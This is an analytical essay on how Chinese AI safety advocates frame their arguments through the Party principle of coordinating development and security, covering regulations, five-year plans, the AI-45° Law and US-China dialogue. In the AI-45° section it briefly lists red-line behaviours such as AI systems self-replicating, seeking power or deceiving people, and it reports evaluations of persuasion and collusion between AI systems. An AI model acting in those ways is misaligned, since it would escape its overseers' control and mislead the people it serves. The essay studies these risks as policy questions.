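# How Chinese advocates of AI safety use the principle of coordinating development and security

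## The principle of coordinating development and security

"Coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全, *tongchou fazhan he anquan*) is a Chinese Communist Party principle that requires officials to plan economic development and national security together, without sacrificing one for the other. Translators also use "integrating" or "balancing", and Chinese state media often use "ensuring both". Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, introduced the phrase in 2014 as guidance for national security work. Over the next decade, Party leaders extended it to economic planning, and China's rules on artificial intelligence (AI) have included a version of it since 2023.

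Chinese advocates of AI safety now argue in the same terms. These scholars, scientists and former officials want to reduce serious AI risks and favour talks with the United States about them. They often argue that safety keeps AI development going and that dialogue protects China's right to develop AI. Both arguments rely on the Party principle, so their reach depends on what Party leaders count as security and what they expect officials to do when security slows growth. The pairing of development and security also appears in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025.

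### Why the exact words matter

Chinese officials call a fixed political wording a *tifa* (提法), or formulation. In *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), the sinologist Michael Schoenhals described control over *tifa* as a form of power. In his account, Party leaders regulate what people write, and through that what they do, by prescribing some phrases and forbidding others.

At the Party congress held every five years, the general secretary delivers a political report that thousands of officials have helped draft and that all later plans must build on. The report conveys shifts in priority to lower officials through small changes in wording or through where a phrase appears. Many Party members miss these changes, according to *What is the Deeper Significance of the Phrase* by the Center for Strategic Translation, an American project that translates Party texts. Party experts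 therefore publish guides to each new report.

Foreign scholars read the documents in much the same way. Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2023) examines one recent formulation, "constructing a new security pattern", in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*. The government keeps its National Security Strategy for 2021–25 secret, but the phrase appeared in the public account of the meeting that reviewed the strategy, and she treats it as a clue to the strategy's contents.

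Someone arguing for a policy in China can use the settled wording to present a proposal as a way of carrying out what the leadership has already decided. If they put the same proposal in other words, readers may ask whether they dispute that decision. Opponents can use the settled wording too, so it does not guarantee success.

### From security slogan to planning principle

The phrase displaced Deng Xiaoping's slogan that development is the "fixed principle", around which he rallied the Party in 1992. For decades, superiors judged local leaders largely by the growth of the places they ran. By the time Xi took office in 2012, the harms were hard to ignore. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* lists corruption, pollution and inequality among them, and adds that China's Ministry of State Security had just learned that the CIA was exploiting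 official corruption to recruit informants inside the Party.

In April 2014 Xi set out an "overall national security concept" (总体国家安全观), which translators also call comprehensive, holistic or total. Under it officials must treat economic, social and political threats to Party rule as seriously as military ones. Xi gave them five pairs of goals to integrate:

- development and security
- external security and internal security
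- the security of the territory and the security of the people
- traditional and non-traditional security
- China's own security and the common security of the world

For several years few people outside the security services used the first of these phrases, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought*, which draws on research by Howard Wang. The 13th Five-Year Plan, in 2016, omitted it and kept the older description of development as the "first priority". Xi himself sometimes went back to growth-centred slogans. Wang says that from 2014 to 2019 leaders were still building agreement on the new framing, and the Center's editors think the delay may show the limits of Xi's power in his first term. The phrase spread faster from 2018. By then Xi had filled more posts with his own people, and a trade war and slower growth had probably weakened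 other officials' faith in trade and investment.

On 29 October 2020 the Central Committee, the Party's body of senior officials, adopted its proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–25) and made the phrase part of the guiding ideology for economic and social development. Jie Dalei, in *理论视野下的安全与发展* ("Security and development in theoretical perspective"), singles out that date because earlier documents had called for coordination without ranking it so highly. The plan itself, published in 2021, was the first five-year plan with a section on the principle. In the political report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, the phrase appeared in the opening historical review, far from the new section on national security. Party theorists now class it as a general principle of government, and a new pair, "safeguarding" and "shaping" national security, has replaced it in the list of five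 pairs.

### Top priority and equal rank

Officials justify the principle by saying that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development. They argue that a poor country can neither pay for its defence nor keep its people's support, and that a country in disorder or under foreign pressure cannot grow steadily.

These claims seem to conflict with Party texts that still call development the "top priority". In a *People's Daily* essay on 31 December 2020, Chen Wenqing, then head of the Ministry of State Security, called development the Party's top priority and the key to all of China's problems, but also wrote that neither development nor security may come at the expense of the other. He reconciled these statements by comparing the two goals to the wheels of a cart or the wings of a bird. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors observe that the contradiction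 disappears if each goal is part of the other.

The argument is thin. A cart does need both wheels, but an official can't use that image to decide whether to adopt a measure that adds some security while somewhat slowing growth. The editors also point out that security officials, including Chen, gained from the principle, because bringing security into development planning also brought them into it.

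A study manual from April 2022 shows how broadly the language of security can be applied. The Party's propaganda department and the office of the Central National Security Commission wrote it for officials across the country. The manual says that economic development is still the foundational work but is not everything. It then recasts existing policies as matters of security. Reducing inequality guards against populism and polarisation, a cleaner environment prevents public discontent, and scientific innovation is a matter of survival. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors cannot tell whether these were the real reasons for the policies, or whether the two bodies attached the language of danger to policies that the leadership already wanted, perhaps because that is the easiest way to move a reluctant bureaucracy. Advocates of AI safety who restate their concerns in the doctrine's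 terms are therefore doing what Party officials do themselves.

The claims have also changed over time. In the 2014 version, development was the "foundation". In March 2023 Xi told the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that security is the foundation of development. Greitens takes the growing frequency of such lines as evidence of a gradual move away from the primacy of growth. She also cites the 2023 crackdown on foreign firms, reportedly under the Ministry of State Security, which risked driving out companies that Chinese planners had thought necessary for growth. Local officials are in a harder position because they have few tools for pursuing national security and only vague measures of success, while growth is still measured in numbers.

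### How the two goals can relate

Jie, an international relations scholar at Peking University, steps outside the Party's language and asks how development and security might relate in theory.

In the simplest case, development and security reinforce each other. Wealth is latent power, as the realist John Mearsheimer holds, and economic life is impossible in the lawless state of nature that Thomas Hobbes described. But Jie remarks that if the two goals only reinforced each other, there would be nothing to coordinate, because more of one would bring more of the other.

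Governments need to coordinate development and security because there are trade-offs between them. Resources are limited, and each further unit put into either goal tends to bring a smaller return. Military spending competes with civilian spending, and the Soviet Union put too much into arms and heavy industry, which harmed it in the long run. Resilience also competes with efficiency. A country that keeps spare capacity and makes its own parts is harder to cut off from supplies, but it gives up the gains from specialisation.

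Development and security also interact between states and over time. As a country grows stronger, others may feel threatened, fairly or not, and try to hold it back, so its pursuit of security ends up hurting its development. Its idea of security also expands. Jie's example is the United States. In 1821 John Quincy Adams wanted it to stay out of foreign conflicts. By the 1940s Franklin Roosevelt was looking for a friendly international environment, and in 2005 George W. Bush set out to end tyranny in the world. Jie doubts that this expansion made the country safer.

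The official formula presents development and security as mutually reinforcing. "Foundation" and "condition" both describe goals that help each other, and the image of the cart doesn't allow for one wheel slowing the other. The verb *tongchou* ("coordinate") does imply that the goals can conflict, since otherwise they wouldn't need coordinating, and in December 2020 Xi spoke of a "dynamic balance" between them. But none of these texts explains how to strike that balance. The formula suits an advocate who can show that a measure serves both goals, but offers little support to one who has to ask for slower growth in exchange for more security.

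### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (no accidents) and security (no threats), so translators have to choose between them each time, and their choices differ. The current five-year plan uses the phrase *anquan jiance* (安全监测) in a sentence on AI risk. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from a project on Chinese legal reform, translates it as "security monitoring", while the newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) translates it as "safety monitoring". The EUCLERA version even switches within the paragraph, using "safety" for the regulatory framework and "security" for the assessments that go with it. None of these choices is wrong, but a Chinese reader sees the same word throughout. When an author writes that AI needs *anquan*, an engineer may think of unreliable systems and a police official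 of hostile ones.

The doctrine also ranks the kinds of *anquan*. Xi's 2014 list began with political and military security, followed by others including economic, cultural, technological and ecological security. Food security and biosecurity were added later. He called political security the fundamental task. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security* gives the 2022 manual's definition of political security as protecting the Communist Party's rule and the system of "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Political security is the only kind that has a full chapter in the manual; even military security does not. The manual describes ideology as the main battlefield and directs officials to watch the internet, schools, and religious and ethnic minorities.

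A chatbot that criticises the Party raises a problem of political security, which this ranking puts first, even when the chatbot works as its engineers intended. A model that could help someone attack a power grid also raises a problem of *anquan*, and by most measures a more serious one, but that problem ranks lower.

### Equal emphasis in the 2023 rules on generative AI

In May 2023 Xi called on the Central National Security Commission to speed up the modernisation of the security system. Greitens notes that the meeting also stressed better governance of data and AI. In April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published strict draft rules for generative AI. Under the draft, providers had to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, and their systems' output had to be true and accurate too. Every service for the public needed a security assessment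 before launch. If a system produced forbidden content, the provider had three months to retrain it to stop this happening again.

The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. Its requirements were weaker than the draft's. Providers now had to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of data and output, and the three-month deadline was gone. Only services capable of shaping public opinion or mobilising people needed the assessment. The rules excluded research and internal uses that did not reach the public in China. A new Article 3 stated the principle that the state places equal emphasis on development and security (发展和安全并重) and combines the promotion of innovation with governance according to law.

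Equal emphasis had raised the standing of security in the five-year plans, where growth had come first. Here it made room for industry, because the regulator's draft had started from control. The evidence is too thin to credit the phrase with the change, since companies and legal scholars had criticised the draft and the measures do not explain why the drafters gave way. Still, the episode shows that an appeal to balance can favour either goal, depending on which has priority at the time.

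The drafters gave up some *anquan* for development, but they hardly changed the rules on political security. Both versions required generated content to respect "core socialist values" and banned content aimed at subverting state power or overthrowing the socialist system.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In October 2025 the Central Committee confirmed the principle for 2026 to 2030. China Daily's *Plan to ensure both development and security* (2025) reported the communique's reasoning that security is the prerequisite for development, and development the guarantee for security. Janes reported that the National People's Congress adopted the full plan at the end of its session of 5 to 12 March 2026.

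The National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026) lists the principle as the last of six that must guide the plan period. Officials are to consolidate security in the course of development, pursue development under secure conditions (在发展中固安全，在安全中谋发展), and prepare for the worst case. The same chapter keeps economic construction as the central task, so it remains unclear how development can come first and also rank equally with security.

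The plan's twenty headline indicators give some idea of how planners measure security. Only two are listed under security, and none covers AI risk. The two security indicators are the capacity to produce about 1.45 trillion *jin* (725 million tonnes) of grain a year and the capacity to produce energy equivalent to 5.8 billion tonnes of standard coal. Both targets are binding, whereas GDP growth is only "expected".

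The plan gives AI much more attention than the previous one did. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counts 52 mentions, up from six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* counts 30, evidently by a narrower method. Most of the passages concern chips, computing power and the "AI+" programme for spreading AI through industry and public services, though one cautiously worded line calls for exploring paths towards general AI. A commentary in Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in the DigiChina forum, called the plan's technology agenda sharper and more driven by security than the last one. The security he describes is mostly Chinese control over the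 supply of chips and software while American export controls last, and has little to do with whether AI systems are safe.

The rules for AI are in Chapter 14. Under its opening line, officials must coordinate the promotion of development with regulation (促进发展和规范管理相统筹) to create a beneficial, safe and fair environment. The verb is the same as in the Party principle, but regulation takes the place of security. The chapter calls for better laws and ethical guidelines, stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and risk management over the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* traces the risk-management language to remarks that Xi made in April 2025 to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. The chapter goes well beyond the 14th Five-Year Plan, which mentioned AI safety technology only briefly.

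The plan names only three dangers: data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Li Yuecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, went further at a press conference during the March session, saying that AI must remain under human control. Advocates who worry about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, can cite the plan's provisions on risk management and emergency response. But they have to argue for themselves that those provisions apply to loss of control.

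## The argument that safety is a condition of development

Advocates who want Chinese officials to act on AI risks rarely ask them to accept slower growth. They argue that growth will not last without safety work. None of them sets the argument out in full, but its steps are easy to reconstruct:

1. China needs AI for economic growth.
2. Serious accidents or misuse would interrupt the development of AI, and that growth with it.
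3. Safety work, such as research, testing and oversight, prevents accidents and misuse or makes them less likely.
4. Therefore, safety work serves development.

This argument takes the Party's claim that security is the condition for development and applies it to AI. It is easier to test than the general claim because its advocates specify what would interrupt growth and what would prevent that.

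### How well the premises hold

Few people in Beijing dispute that China needs AI for growth. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that China develops AI mainly to drive its economic transition, modernise the country and improve people's lives, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). A research note by Bank of China (2025) on AI in Chinese and American industry quotes Xi calling AI an important support for "high-quality development", and links this to the "AI+" policy. But that policy is about putting AI to use, and it doesn't follow that growth depends on building the most capable systems possible. Someone who wants to slow work on those systems can therefore still accept that China needs AI for growth.

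The evidence that accidents would interrupt growth is thinner. Lu Chuanying, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, suggests how they might do so in *人工智能：一项战略性技术的应用及治理* ("Artificial intelligence: the application and governance of a strategic technology"). He expects safety problems at every level as AI develops, and warns that confidence in AI will fall if governments handle them badly. His closest example is from the months after ChatGPT appeared, when some companies hesitated to build generative AI because they were unsure about content security and intellectual property. In his account, Politburo statements in April and July 2023 then set the tone for rapid development. The example shows that doubt can hold back investment, but the companies' doubt did not come from an accident.

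The argument also covers only harms that would hold back development. A harm that falls mainly on people abroad, or on people in China with little economic influence, may not slow Chinese AI at all. The argument does cover human extinction, which would interrupt development, but it leaves out the main reason extinction would be bad.

The claim that safety work prevents accidents is plausible for ordinary faults, which engineers can find and fix. It is least certain for frontier AI risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable systems, such as help with cyber or biological attacks, or loss of control. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points out that tests can reveal a dangerous capability in a model but can't reliably rule one out. A model that passes may fail in a slightly different setting or after further training. The researchers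 also don't know whether technical research can solve the underlying problems in time. The paper's 25 authors include three prominent Chinese advocates from Tsinghua University: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that some safety work serves development, not how much of it does or what officials should do when further safety work would reduce growth by more than it protects.

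### What advocates have asked for

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used the argument to defend even a pause in training advanced AI. In March 2023 an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May a one-sentence "Statement on AI Risk" ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng (2023) responded in the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, with *Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety*. He denied that either text aimed to impede AI and wrote that they sought paths to its "steady and healthy development", a phrase he used four times in the short essay.

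The argument depends on the word "healthy". A six-month pause slows development but may make it healthier. If development means good rather than fast development, a pause can contribute to it. However, nobody can measure health in this sense, so an opponent can call faster release healthy too.

Presenting safety as necessary for development answers the charge that safety work obstructs development. Zeng's strongest reasons for safety, though, are duties to other people, which would hold even if safety work did nothing for the economy. He held that people have a right to know the potential risks and that developers have an obligation to make sure AI poses no existential risk. He has since argued, in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), that safety should be the top priority.

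At the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang Ya-Qin proposed that AI developers put 10 per cent of their funds into studying risk, Yicai reported. He considered the risks manageable while AI remained mostly in software, but expected them to grow quickly once it controlled robots and drones or connected to the human brain. He expected another rapid increase once AI spread through economic, financial and military systems. He concluded that developers had to "simultaneously develop and govern".

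A fixed share of spending suits the Party principle well because the safety budget grows with the industry and nobody has to stop. But Zhang also put his name to a paper by Bengio and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2024, that called for a much larger share. It urged major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, and governments to be ready to halt the development of systems with worrying capabilities. Yicai's short report of the Beijing speech mentions no such halt. Zhang may have adjusted his request to a Chinese audience of officials and executives, although the two figures are shares of different totals and a paper with so many authors is bound to involve compromise. He has kept working on extreme risks. In April 2026 he joined other scientists in London in a statement warning that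 unskilled non-state groups might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), Yao Xu of Fudan University's Development Institute warns that risks could spiral out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, and that improper governance could stifle innovation. He proposes "full-cycle" governance, in which developers consider security from the first stages of research and design, regulators apply different levels of oversight at deployment, and monitoring and emergency response continue while a system runs. As written, this proposal goes further than the 2023 rules on generative AI, which exempted research that did not reach the public.

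Yao supports his case with figures on the industry's growth. China had launched more than 100 models with over a billion parameters by early 2024, and he puts the number of its AI companies above 4,500. Growth on that scale alongside new rules is good evidence that the rules did not stifle the industry, but not that they helped it, since companies might have grown as fast, or faster, without them. Yao also does not offer a way to tell when governance has become too heavy.

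By 2026 this reasoning was common in official and semi-official writing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance") that industry can develop sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". An opinion article in Beijing Review (2026) warned that innovation without safeguards may drift off course.

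Senior officials prefer to compare safety to a car's brakes. In his Davos remarks, Ding likened AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not feel safe accelerating without being sure that the brakes worked. Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, used the same image in a *Newsweek* interview before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to CGTN (2026), he called competition between the two countries in AI "only natural", but urged them to put equal emphasis on development and security and to "check brakes before setting off". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, took the remark as a sign that Beijing might discuss safety issues beyond the one that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named, the spread of powerful models to non-state actors.

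The brake is a more useful image than the cart with two wheels because a brake is meant to slow the car. Xie's version also puts the check before the journey, which is close to an argument for testing a model before release. But Ding mentioned the brake as a reason to accelerate with confidence, and neither he nor Xie described what should make the driver stop.

### The AI-45° Law

Engineers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, have turned the principle into a diagram. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented the "AI-45° Law" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou co-authored, set it out more fully that December. The "law" is a proposed guideline for developers and has no legal force.

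The diagram has capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Along a 45-degree line, each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. The paper allows developers to depart from this line within a range.

AI falls below the line when its capability exceeds its safety, and Yang and colleagues call the result "crippled AI". In Chinese, Zhou used the word for "lame" (跛脚), which recalls the official metaphor of a cart's two wheels. The paper places current AI well below the line because developers mostly deal with safety after they have built a model. Their simulated attacks miss some weaknesses, people can tamper with their watermarks, and the filters they add often make the model less useful. Yang and colleagues expect these powerful but fragile systems to weaken public trust and limit the adoption of AI, which is an engineering version of the claim that unsafe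 AI interrupts development.

Two more boundaries divide the area below the line. The "red line" marks off the lower right of the diagram, where capability is high, safety is low and the outcome could be catastrophic and irreversible. The paper's examples, taken from an international scientists' statement, are systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The "yellow line" gives early warning. Models need only basic tests until they reach it and much stricter assurance once they cross it.

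Zhou also said in his speech that AI could fluctuate in the short term but should not stay above the line for long, with safety ahead of performance, because that would hinder development and industrial use (*Xinmin Evening News*, 2024). Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) repeats this limit in English, but the December paper does not state it. The limit implies that a developer can be too safe, which fits the Party principle that neither development nor security may come at the expense of the other.

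The angle's precision is misleading because capability and safety have no common unit. The angle depends on how each axis is scaled, so two laboratories could place the same model on opposite sides of the line.

A developer whose systems are below the line can also reach it only if safety advances faster than capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the systems have a capability of 8 and a safety of 5, and that safety research can add one unit a year. If capability also rises by one unit a year, the two advance at the same rate, as the law recommends, but the gap stays at 3. To close it, the developer must either speed up safety research or pause capability gains for three years. The paper argues that current AI is far below the line, so its diagram implies a period in which safety outpaces capability.

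Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two risk thresholds to sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can deploy a green model routinely while monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers of a red model must suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risks enough. At least one Chinese application of the principle therefore includes a pause, though a research institute can't impose it on companies.

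None of the 18 models the laboratory assessed, all available by July 2025, crossed a red line, so the rule on suspension was not triggered. Newer models tended to score worse on safety than older ones in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion between AI systems. These results are now well over a year old and reveal little about current models.

Shanghai AI Lab's evidence that safety and capability can improve together comes from its paper *SafeWork-R1* (2025). The lab further trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, using separate models to judge the safety, values and factual soundness of its answers. Scores rose by an average of 46.54 per cent on safety tests and 13.45 per cent on seven general tests.

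Whether safety made the model more capable is less clear. The researchers also taught it to reason in long chains and rewarded it for general ability, which could explain its gains on the general tests. The safety tests mostly examined how the model handled harmful or risky requests. In one example, a user asked for snowboarding tips alongside a picture of a stunt in a city, and the model added a warning about protective gear. Such a warning is useful, but it is little evidence that people could keep control of a far more capable system.

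### When a pause serves development

A calculation with invented numbers and arbitrary units shows how the argument can support a pause. Releasing a new AI system immediately would bring China a gain of 100, with a 10 per cent chance of an accident that causes a loss of *L*. Testing the system first reduces the gain by 15 and cuts the chance of an accident to 2 per cent. Pausing reduces the gain by 60, because it comes later, but removes the danger. The expected result of each choice is the remaining gain minus the chance of an accident multiplied by *L*.

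| Choice | Expected result | If *L* = 400 | If *L* = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 − 0.10*L* | 60 | −300 |
| Test, then release | 85 − 0.02*L* | 77 | 5 |
| Pause | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Testing gives the best result and a pause the worst when the loss is 400, but a pause is best by a wide margin when the loss is 4,000. At a loss of 2,250, both yield 40. Below 187.5, immediate release is best because the test costs more than the harm it prevents.

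Every figure in this calculation is a gain or loss to development, and safety has no value of its own. A pause is still the better choice if the possible loss is large enough, so the principle of coordinating development and security does not logically rule one out. Two officials can apply the principle faithfully and disagree about whether to pause because one is thinking of a damaging fraud and the other of a loss of control over AI.

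The choice between testing and a pause also depends on how good the tests are. If testing cuts the chance of an accident only to 5 per cent, the pause becomes the better option once an accident would cause a loss of 900. Anyone who doubts that current tests can rule out dangerous capabilities, as Bengio and colleagues do, therefore has reason to favour a pause even when the possible loss is much smaller.

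The calculation is heavily simplified. Nobody knows the real probabilities of frontier AI risks, and a pause removes the danger only if researchers use the time to find a remedy. Averaging the outcomes also treats a catastrophe as an ordinary loss that later gains could offset, although there might be no later gains.

The argument also treats China as a single decision-maker. Suppose that the company deciding whether to test before release receives the full gain of 100 but can lose at most 150 before it goes bankrupt. For that company, immediate release is worth 85 and testing 82, even if an accident would cost the country 4,000. Safety work can serve national development while reducing a company's expected profit. In that case, only outside pressure, such as regulation or liability, would make the company test.

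### A rival who does not pause

The argument's largest omission is a foreign rival. Lu accepts most of the argument and wants more spending on governance because it would remove worries that hang over AI's development. But he rejects halting the technology and insists that great powers must always stay at its forefront. He also attributes some of the fear that AI will escape human control to science fiction and to the difficulty of understanding the technology. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely and falling behind is dangerous will reach Lu's conclusion from the same premises Zeng used to defend the pause letter.

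Bengio and colleagues warn that without breakthroughs in safety research, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. Ding warned at Davos that disorderly competition between countries could become a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people neglect.

Suppose the invented example also includes a rival that releases a similar system without testing. The rival's system has its own 10 per cent chance of causing the same loss of 4,000, and the damage would reach China too. The accident can happen only once. If China pauses, its expected result falls from 40 to −360, because the rival's system remains dangerous. If China tests and then releases, the combined chance of an accident is 11.8 per cent and the expected result is −387. If China releases immediately, the combined chance is 19 per cent and the expected result is −660.

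The pause is still the best choice, but it now beats testing by only 27. If China would lose more than 27 in markets or military strength by falling behind the rival, testing becomes the better choice. A Chinese official could therefore believe that a catastrophe is a serious possibility and still oppose pausing alone. If the rival pauses too, China's result returns to 40, which is 400 better than the best it can do alone.

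## The argument that dialogue protects China's right to develop AI

China would benefit far more from a pause in AI development if the United States paused too, so anyone in Beijing who takes the risks seriously has a reason to talk to US officials. Chinese officials also have a reason to distrust such talks, because the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds since October 2022 and could use a joint statement that AI is dangerous to justify more restrictions.

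Advocates reply that talks would instead protect China's development rights, a term for the claim that every country is equally entitled to develop and use AI and that others may not obstruct it. They argue that if the two governments agree on a short list of real dangers, the United States will find it harder to justify restrictions on everything else. They add that China can help write the rules by taking part, and that if the terms are reciprocal, it will not be the only country under inspection.

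### Where the language of rights comes from

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs linked that claim to the Party principle in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry asks all countries to put equal emphasis on development and security, and states that countries of every size, strength and social system should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but the American chip controls are the obvious target. The ministry also calls for testing based on risk and for AI that always remains under human control, so an advocate can cite the same document for both safety and rights.

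A right to develop AI can mean that other countries must not interfere with what a country does with its own resources. It can also mean that they must keep selling it what it needs, which is a much larger claim. The initiative is closer to the second meaning, since it treats a break in the supply chain as a form of obstruction. If the US refused to sell American chips, it would violate the right only in this second sense. But US controls also bind foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, and stopping a willing third party from selling looks more like interference.

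The Chinese original opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI and "maliciously" cutting the supply chain. The official English translation omits the adverb both times, which makes the objection broader. The Chinese wording could allow a restriction with an honest safety purpose, but it doesn't specify who would judge motives.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) focuses more on practical measures. Its 13 points do not repeat the claim of an equal right to develop AI. The plan calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to let "non-sensitive" technology resources flow openly, which implies that some technology is sensitive, but it does not indicate which. The point on safety covers risk assessment, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. The plan also proposes platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments,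 and lists this under help for developing countries, as a contribution to their development.

The plan carries less authority than the initiative. The Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI pointed out in its *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) that the plan appeared under the name of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, not directly from the central government, and that nobody had publicly said which body would carry it out. China returned to the language of rights two months later, when Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a United Nations meeting in September 2025 that governance should ensure every country's right to develop AI, with equal participation, decision-making and benefits.

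Xi opened the 2026 conference on 17 July with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (2026). In the second of his four points, on security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and to any country putting its own security ahead of everyone else's. The official English text does not mention rights, though Xi did warn against "new historical injustice" towards countries that lack AI.

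Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, noted that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. The order of his sentences is just as useful to advocates of talks, who can now cite one paragraph by the Party's leader both for keeping AI under control and against securitisation (treating ordinary matters, such as trade in chips or open-source software, as national security threats).

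Other governments have taken up the argument. In September 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister warned the UN Security Council that safety measures should not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, read this as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls, or on rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 28 other countries.

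### Cai Cuihong's three principles

The fullest version of the argument comes from Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai. China Daily published her essay on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was in Beijing. The essay was in English, so she was addressing Americans as well as Chinese officials.

Cai (2026) begins *Shared safety responsibility* by warning that, without basic trust between China and the United States, security concerns could overwhelm trade in AI products, technological cooperation and industrial ties. She adds that the harder each country tries to secure itself through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. She proposes "guardrails", such as risk alerts, incident reports and limits on high-risk uses, and says they should follow three principles.

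| Principle | What Cai would accept | What she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Exchanges on risk classification, incident reporting, testing methods and deepfake detection | One country's test results as the international standard; intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters |
| Boundaries | Talks on cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, critical infrastructure and nuclear command | Using AI security to securitise civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent |
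| Openness | Roles for the United Nations, standards bodies, BRICS and developing countries | A closed club of a few technological powers |

Cai states what she refuses as specifically as what she offers, so a Chinese official who fears that safety talks will become a way to inspect and restrain Chinese companies can see exactly where her cooperation would end.

### What a short list of dangers can protect

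Cai's boundaries work only if they protect whatever is left off the list, and a list alone doesn't do that. Two governments can agree that AI-enabled cyberattacks are dangerous without agreeing that cloud services are harmless. An American official could even cite the agreement to justify restricting the chips Chinese companies use to train models capable of such attacks. To protect everything else, the governments would also have to promise not to restrict trade in AI on security grounds unless they can connect the restriction to a listed danger. Cai wants something like this when she objects to AI security as an "all-purpose justification", but she does not propose a rule that would hold either government to it.

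The protection would therefore be political. A company fighting a new restriction could cite an agreed text, and officials would have to explain why they had gone beyond it. Chinese state media already argue this way. In June 2026, a few weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) accused some American institutions, companies and politicians of putting up barriers to cooperation despite that consensus. This example shows how an agreement can be used to argue against restrictions, but it isn't evidence that agreements prevent them.

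Cai's boundary is also difficult to apply because the same system can fall on both sides of it. Cai wants to discuss cyberattacks but leave open-source models alone. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and a capable one may help attackers as well as programmers.

Some evidence supports her caution about restricting them. Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to defend the company against an attack. According to Roytburg, the team used an open Chinese model instead. But Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Chinese authorities were themselves considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models (recounted in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). If China adopts such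 controls, it will find it harder to describe other countries' controls as a breach of rights.

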